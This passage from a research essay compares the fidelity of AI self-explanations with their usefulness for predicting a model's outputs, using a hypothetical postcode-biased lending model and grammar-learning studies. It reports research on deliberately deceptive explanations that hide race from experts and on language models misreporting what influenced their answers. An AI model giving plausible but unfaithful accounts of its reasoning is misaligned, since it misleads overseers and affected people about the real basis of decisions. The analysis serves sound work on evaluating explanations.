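$$\text{usefulness} = \text{share where } h_r(x) = f(x) \;-\; \text{share where } h_0(x) = f(x)$$

Under this definition, a report's usefulness depends on the receiver and the test inputs, not on how the reporter arrives at $f(x)$. The same report can therefore be useful in one experiment and useless in another.

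Fidelity is agreement between the report and the process that produced the behaviour, regardless of who reads the report. We would assess it by splitting the report into claims, such as "the model uses income" and "it approves anyone who earns over £40,000", and checking each one against what happens inside the model. A report has high fidelity if its claims are true and cover the steps that matter to the answer.

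Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that fidelity should be a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates the process, so it loses information, and a strict standard would fail nearly every explanation. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. They also distinguish fidelity from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

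The term "fidelity" can cause confusion because many machine-learning papers use it for the share of a model's outputs that an explanation reproduces. This measures prediction, so an explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong about the process that produced the outputs.

### Four explanations of one lending model

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, 500 from northern postcodes and 500 from southern ones. The model approves everyone from the north and refuses everyone from the south. In the north 90 percent of applicants earn over £40,000, and in the south 10 percent do. A receiver who knows only that the model approves half of applicants will guess and get 50 percent right. The table shows how accurately he predicts the model's decisions with each of four explanations, first for all applicants and then for the 100 who are either northerners earning £40,000 or less or southerners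 earning more.

| Explanation | All applicants | Income and postcode disagree | True of the process? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| "I approve people from the north" | 100% | 100% | yes |
| "I approve people who earn over £40,000" | 90% | 0% | no |
| A printout of every calculation the model makes | 50% | 50% | yes |
| "I approve people who have kept one job for two years" | 50% | 50% | no |

The explanation about jobs is false. It is also useless, because time in a job is unrelated to postcode or income in this example. The explanation about the north is true and useful.

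The printout is true but useless to a person. If the model makes 10 million calculations for each applicant, a receiver who did one per second, day and night, would need about 116 days to predict one decision, so he would give up and guess. A computer could run the same calculations and predict every decision. The printout's usefulness therefore depends on who receives it, even though its fidelity stays the same.

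The explanation about income is useful but false, and an ordinary test may not reveal this. Income and postcode point to different decisions for only one applicant in ten, so a random sample of 20 would include no such applicants about 12 percent of the time. Even in a larger sample, the receiver would be right about 90 percent of the time, which would suggest that the explanation is good but incomplete. If he were tested on only the 100 applicants whose income and postcode conflict, he would be wrong about every one.

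Researchers have built explanations like this deliberately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, made a program that classified defendants on bail as risky or not, partly by race and gender. They then used an algorithm to find a set of rules that matched the program's outputs but left out race and gender and included details people expect to matter, such as earlier spells in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the program when shown these rules as when shown its real ones. If that is a ratio of percentages, at most about one expert in ten trusted the program when shown its real rules.

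Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can match every output of a program and still mislead people in this way. This can happen when the remaining features contain enough information to work out the missing ones. If a person's housing, job and family situation together reveal his race, a rule about those features can produce the same outputs as a rule about race.

### Rules that select the right strings

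People's reports can go wrong in the same way. The rules that students reported to Dulany and colleagues closely predicted the students' judgements. But each student's rules formed only a correlated grammar, which differed from the experimenter's grammar but picked out many of the same strings.

A reported rule that only correlates with the experimenter's rule may still be exactly what the learner used. Dienes and Altmann define learning a grammar as acquiring some content whose classifications correlate with the correct ones, which leaves open what that content is. To judge a report's fidelity, we therefore have to compare it not with the experimenter's rule but with the learner's own process, which may differ from both.

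The experimenter rejects the invalid string MXVT by tracing paths through the grammar. A learner might reject it because the pair MX looks unfamiliar, and then report that she follows a rule against MX. Tracing paths, judging familiarity and applying the rule all give the same answer. A yoked partner who uses her rule will do well, but we can't tell from his success whether she had the rule in mind when she judged the strings or only noticed afterwards what her choices had in common.

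In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) distinguishes behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. The rule guides the behaviour only if it is also one of the causes, and Quine adds that the person must know the rule and be able to state it.

His example is two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The books' rules are different but allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, but each set guides only half of the boys. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides them.

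Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, who held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules. He didn't call this impossible, but he asked what evidence could favour one set over another that allows the same sentences. He suggested looking at whether speakers accept certain transformations or inferences and not others. He argued that asking speakers which rules they follow would not help, because the researchers had not yet worked out what their own question meant.

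This objection is weaker for the lending model, because we can specify what using postcode instead of income would mean. The model's decision would change if the applicant moved but not if she got a raise. The objection is stronger for a learner who reports a rule against MX, unless the experimenter can specify what the learner would do differently if she were relying on familiarity.

Behaviour that fits a rule has misled researchers before. In a 1977 experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, Reber and Lewis had people study some of a grammar's strings and then rearrange scrambled letters to make the rest. The frequencies of letter pairs in people's solutions matched those in the whole grammar better than those in the strings they had studied. This seemed to show that they had learned the rules, but correct solutions had to contain the pairs that were scarce in the study list, since the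 two sets of strings together made up the whole grammar. Perruchet and colleagues later found the same pattern in people trained only on letter pairs, who had never seen a whole string to learn the rules from.

### From good predictions to a true account

Despite these problems, good predictions are some evidence of fidelity. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The report helps a receiver predict the reporter's behaviour on varied new inputs.
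2. Reports by outsiders help less.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that the report describes the reporter's process.

If all three hold, the report probably reflects the process. Mayne and colleagues make a similar argument for language models. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. But the argument needs the converse, that explanations which help observers predict the model are faithful. The principle also has exceptions, since the printout of the lending model's calculations is faithful but doesn't help an observer who has to work by hand.

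How far a gain in prediction supports fidelity depends on how often unfaithful reports produce a gain too. If $F$ means that the report is faithful and $G$ that it improves prediction, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(G \mid F)\,P(F) + P(G \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

How strongly a gain in prediction supports a report's fidelity depends mainly on how hard it is for an unfaithful report to produce that gain. As an invented example, suppose a report has a 0.5 probability of being faithful, and we expect 90 percent of faithful reports to improve prediction. If 60 percent of unfaithful reports would also improve it, a gain raises the probability of fidelity only to 0.6. If only 10 percent of unfaithful reports improve prediction on a harder test, the same gain raises the probability to 0.9.

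Varied inputs make it harder for a wrong explanation to predict well, but only if features that usually go together vary separately. A thousand ordinary applicants differ in many respects, but their incomes and postcodes are still correlated. The real data that Mayne and colleagues used for most of their test cases contain such correlations. They partly solve the problem by letting the inputs they compare differ in at most two features. If two patients differ only in age, any change in the model's answer must come from age or from chance. But if two applicants differ in both income and postcode, an explanation that cites either one will lead to the same prediction.

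Comparing a reporter's explanations with an outsider's tests whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that a gain alone doesn't confirm that an explanation contains the true criteria, and they found that models' own explanations did slightly better than other models' explanations. But a reporter can know more than an outsider about a correlation and still be wrong about the cause.

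Suppose an outsider guesses that the bank approves people who earn over £30,000. If 95 percent of northern applicants and 30 percent of southern ones earn that much, her guess predicts 82.5 percent of the decisions. The model's claim about £40,000 predicts 90 percent, perhaps because the model has learned which incomes usually go with its approvals. That is 40 points better than having no report and 7.5 points better than the outsider's guess. Premises 1 and 2 are true of ordinary applicants, even though the model never uses income to make its decisions.

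The third premise is therefore the weakest, because it assumes that researchers have excluded rival explanations such as this one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another rival. In their invented example, a system highlights random but meaningful words when a model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system learn to trust the model when its explanations look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. These people are judging whether the model is right, not predicting its answers, but the improvement again comes from something other than fidelity.

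Even a report that survives every test with new inputs may be wrong about the steps. In the sugar factory task, one person might add the current output to the target and halve the result. Another might work out the gap between the two and move half of that distance from the current output. With an output of 5 and a target of 9, they calculate

$$\frac{5 + 9}{2} = 7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 + \frac{9 - 5}{2} = 7$$

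and they will agree for every output and target. If each gave the other's account, both reports would be false about the arithmetic and no choice of workforce would ever reveal it. Both would still be right that the choice depends on the output and the target and on nothing else.

Good predictions on well-chosen inputs can therefore support claims about which factors a decision depends on much better than claims about how the reporter combines those factors. Karvonen and colleagues make only the first kind of claim. They treat an explanation as an experimentally testable claim about the model's behaviour, not as an account of its internal computation.

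### Is simulatability a restricted kind of fidelity?

Hong and Roth, following Chen and colleagues, write that simulatability can be seen as a special case of faithfulness, the term that papers on language models use for fidelity. On this view, an explanation is faithful if some predictor can use it to reproduce the model's outputs, and simulatable if that predictor is a person or a language model.

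If an explanation is a set of exact rules, a researcher can run the rules and count how often they give the model's answer. An explanation in ordinary language needs a reader, called a simulator, to turn it into predictions. If a competent reader draws a clear prediction from an explanation and the model does something else, the explanation has probably left out or misstated something. But Hong and Roth separate faithfulness from the practical question of whether explanations that may not be strictly faithful can still help people predict a model.

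The problem with this view is that it defines faithfulness by outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness depend on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They stated the assumption to show what researchers were relying on, and did not evaluate it themselves, leaving that to later work.

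The two people in the sugar factory are a counterexample, since they make the same choices by different steps. The assumption also implies that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. If both people described their arithmetic accurately, their accounts would differ, so the assumption would count accurate self-description as unfaithful.

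Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, attack the assumption from the other side. Language models are often nondeterministic, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" the rest. Two runs will agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

so two exact copies of the model would disagree 42 percent of the time. Taken literally, the assumption would mean that they reason differently. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question many times and comparing how often each answer occurs. But the explanations can vary between runs too, so a single explanation of a single answer may not represent what the model usually does.

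Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that asking for an explanation can change how accurate its answers are. The second effect is a kind of reactivity, since the request for a report changes the decision the report is supposed to describe. An explanation could then accurately describe the decision the model made when asked to explain itself, but not the one it makes in normal use.

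These objections concern tests of faithfulness in general. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability separately because they think it is rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility. Their points about nondeterminism and wording still apply to it, since a simulator has to predict the same unstable answers. These problems make simulatability scores harder to interpret but don't show that they are useless as evidence. The stronger objection is still that an explanation can lead to correct predictions of the outputs while misdescribing the process.

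### Inputs that break the correlation

The simplest way to test whether a report that predicts well also describes the process accurately is to find or create inputs for which the reported rule and its rivals predict different answers. For the lending model, these are the high earners in the south and the low earners in the north.

Perruchet and Pacteau tested whether people judge the strings of an artificial grammar only by their pairs of letters. If they do, they should reject strings that contain a forbidden pair but accept strings that put permitted pairs in a forbidden order. According to Shanks and St. John, people scored 22 at detecting forbidden pairs and only 7 at detecting forbidden orders, on a scale where zero means random judgement. A learner who reported a list of good pairs would therefore describe nearly, but not entirely, what most people do, because the score for forbidden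 orders was above zero.

Testing several edits can also narrow down a cause. Karvonen and colleagues traced a coding mistake to the names "max" and "min". Neutral names nearly eliminated the mistake, but that result didn't show whether any meaningful name would cause it. In further edits, "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The cause therefore seems to be names that suggest a range, so an explanation that blamed descriptive names in general would have been too broad.

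Removing a feature to test an explanation can mislead if the process has a backup. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. They suggest that an explanation citing those words would then be unfaithful. But the model may have used those words when they were present and used other features once they were gone. Similarly, a bank might refuse someone a loan because of her debts but, if she had none, refuse her for having no credit history. Edited inputs can also be so unnatural that the model stops behaving normally.

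### Influences that the experimenter planted

An experimenter can supply a cause, such as a remark that gives the user's opinion about the answer, instead of searching for one. A faithful explanation should mention the opinion if removing the remark changes the answer, and should not give the opinion as the reason if the answer stays the same.

The experimenter needs both kinds of case. Suppose the opinion matters in half of all cases. Model A cites it in 90 percent of the cases where it matters and 85 percent of those where it does not, and for model B the figures are 60 and 20 percent (all these numbers are invented). When model A cites the opinion, the probability that it really mattered is

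$$\frac{90}{90 + 85} \approx 0.51$$

which is barely above the 0.5 that we would assume without any explanation. For model B the probability is 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75. Model A mentions the planted influence more often when it is real, yet its explanations are much less informative. A test that counted only mentions of real influences would rank the two models the wrong way round.

Tests with planted cues cover only the influences the experimenter chose. A model can learn to admit that a professor's opinion influenced its answer and still misreport every other influence. Hase and Potts's training produced far larger gains with such cues (about 35 points) than without them (about 2). Mayne and colleagues also note that as models improve, fewer cues change their answers, which leaves researchers fewer cases where a model has an influence to admit. They call this a vanishing signal. If a model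 passes because the cues no longer affect it, its explanations may be no more faithful than before.

### Changes inside the reporter

When two processes give the same answer to every input, researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses. Suppose a model runs the sugar factory perfectly and explains that it moves the output by half the gap between its current level and the target. If that is true, something inside the model should represent the gap. With an output of 5 and a target of 9, the gap is 4. A researcher could change only that internal value, to 8. A model that uses the gap would now choose 5 + 8/2 = 9 instead of 7. If the model averages the output and the target directly, there is no such value to change, or changing something that resembles it still leaves the choice at 7.

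The researcher needs to change the internal value as well as find it, because a lending model could contain a clear record of each applicant's income and never use it. Finding that record would seem to confirm the false explanation that cites income. If changing the record left the decision the same, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, provided the model didn't hold a second copy elsewhere.

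In people, extra practice can make a similar but much cruder change. An experimenter could add some strings containing MX to a learner's practice without mentioning that they are invalid. If the learner judges by familiarity, she should start accepting strings with MX even though her stated rule forbids them. If she also withdraws the rule, the result is ambiguous, because the new strings may have taught her a different one.

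Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, and asked it to predict whether edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, in only 0.6 percent of cases did one tool's descriptions explicitly state that the first caused the second.

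The descriptions may still have been accurate about what the model was representing, but of no use to someone who needed to know what caused what. Similarly, a true list of everything on a loan officer's desk would not tell us why she refused a loan. The researchers excluded tools that change the model's activity, because a predictor with such a tool could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

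### When is usefulness enough?

If the aim is to improve a beginner's performance, it usually doesn't matter whether the instructions describe what the expert does. A false account of the expert's thinking does no harm to a partner who uses it to sort letter strings correctly, or to a trainee who uses it to tell male chicks from female ones, as long as they keep seeing the same kinds of strings and chicks.

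Usefulness can also be enough when people can check an explanation on its merits. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a language model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. She can judge whether a blood test supports a diagnosis without knowing whether the model used it. They also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Both claims can be right because the doctor acts on the medical evidence, not on a belief about how the model works.

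The explanation may stop predicting well when circumstances change. If cheaper housing lowered the share of high earners in the north to 60 percent and new offices raised it in the south to 40 percent, the income explanation would predict only 60 percent of the bank's decisions, down from 90, although the model had not changed. Someone who relied on the earlier test would have no warning. An explanation that named the postcodes would be as accurate as before.

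Usefulness is also not enough when someone's rights depend on the real reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If the real reason is race, an explanation that matches every prediction without mentioning race would help hide that from the court.

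The same applies to anyone who wants to change the outcome. A southern applicant who believed that the bank had refused her because of her income might spend a year getting a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again. Similarly, if the bank decided that its model was unfair to people on low incomes and removed income from the application form, the model would keep making the same decisions.
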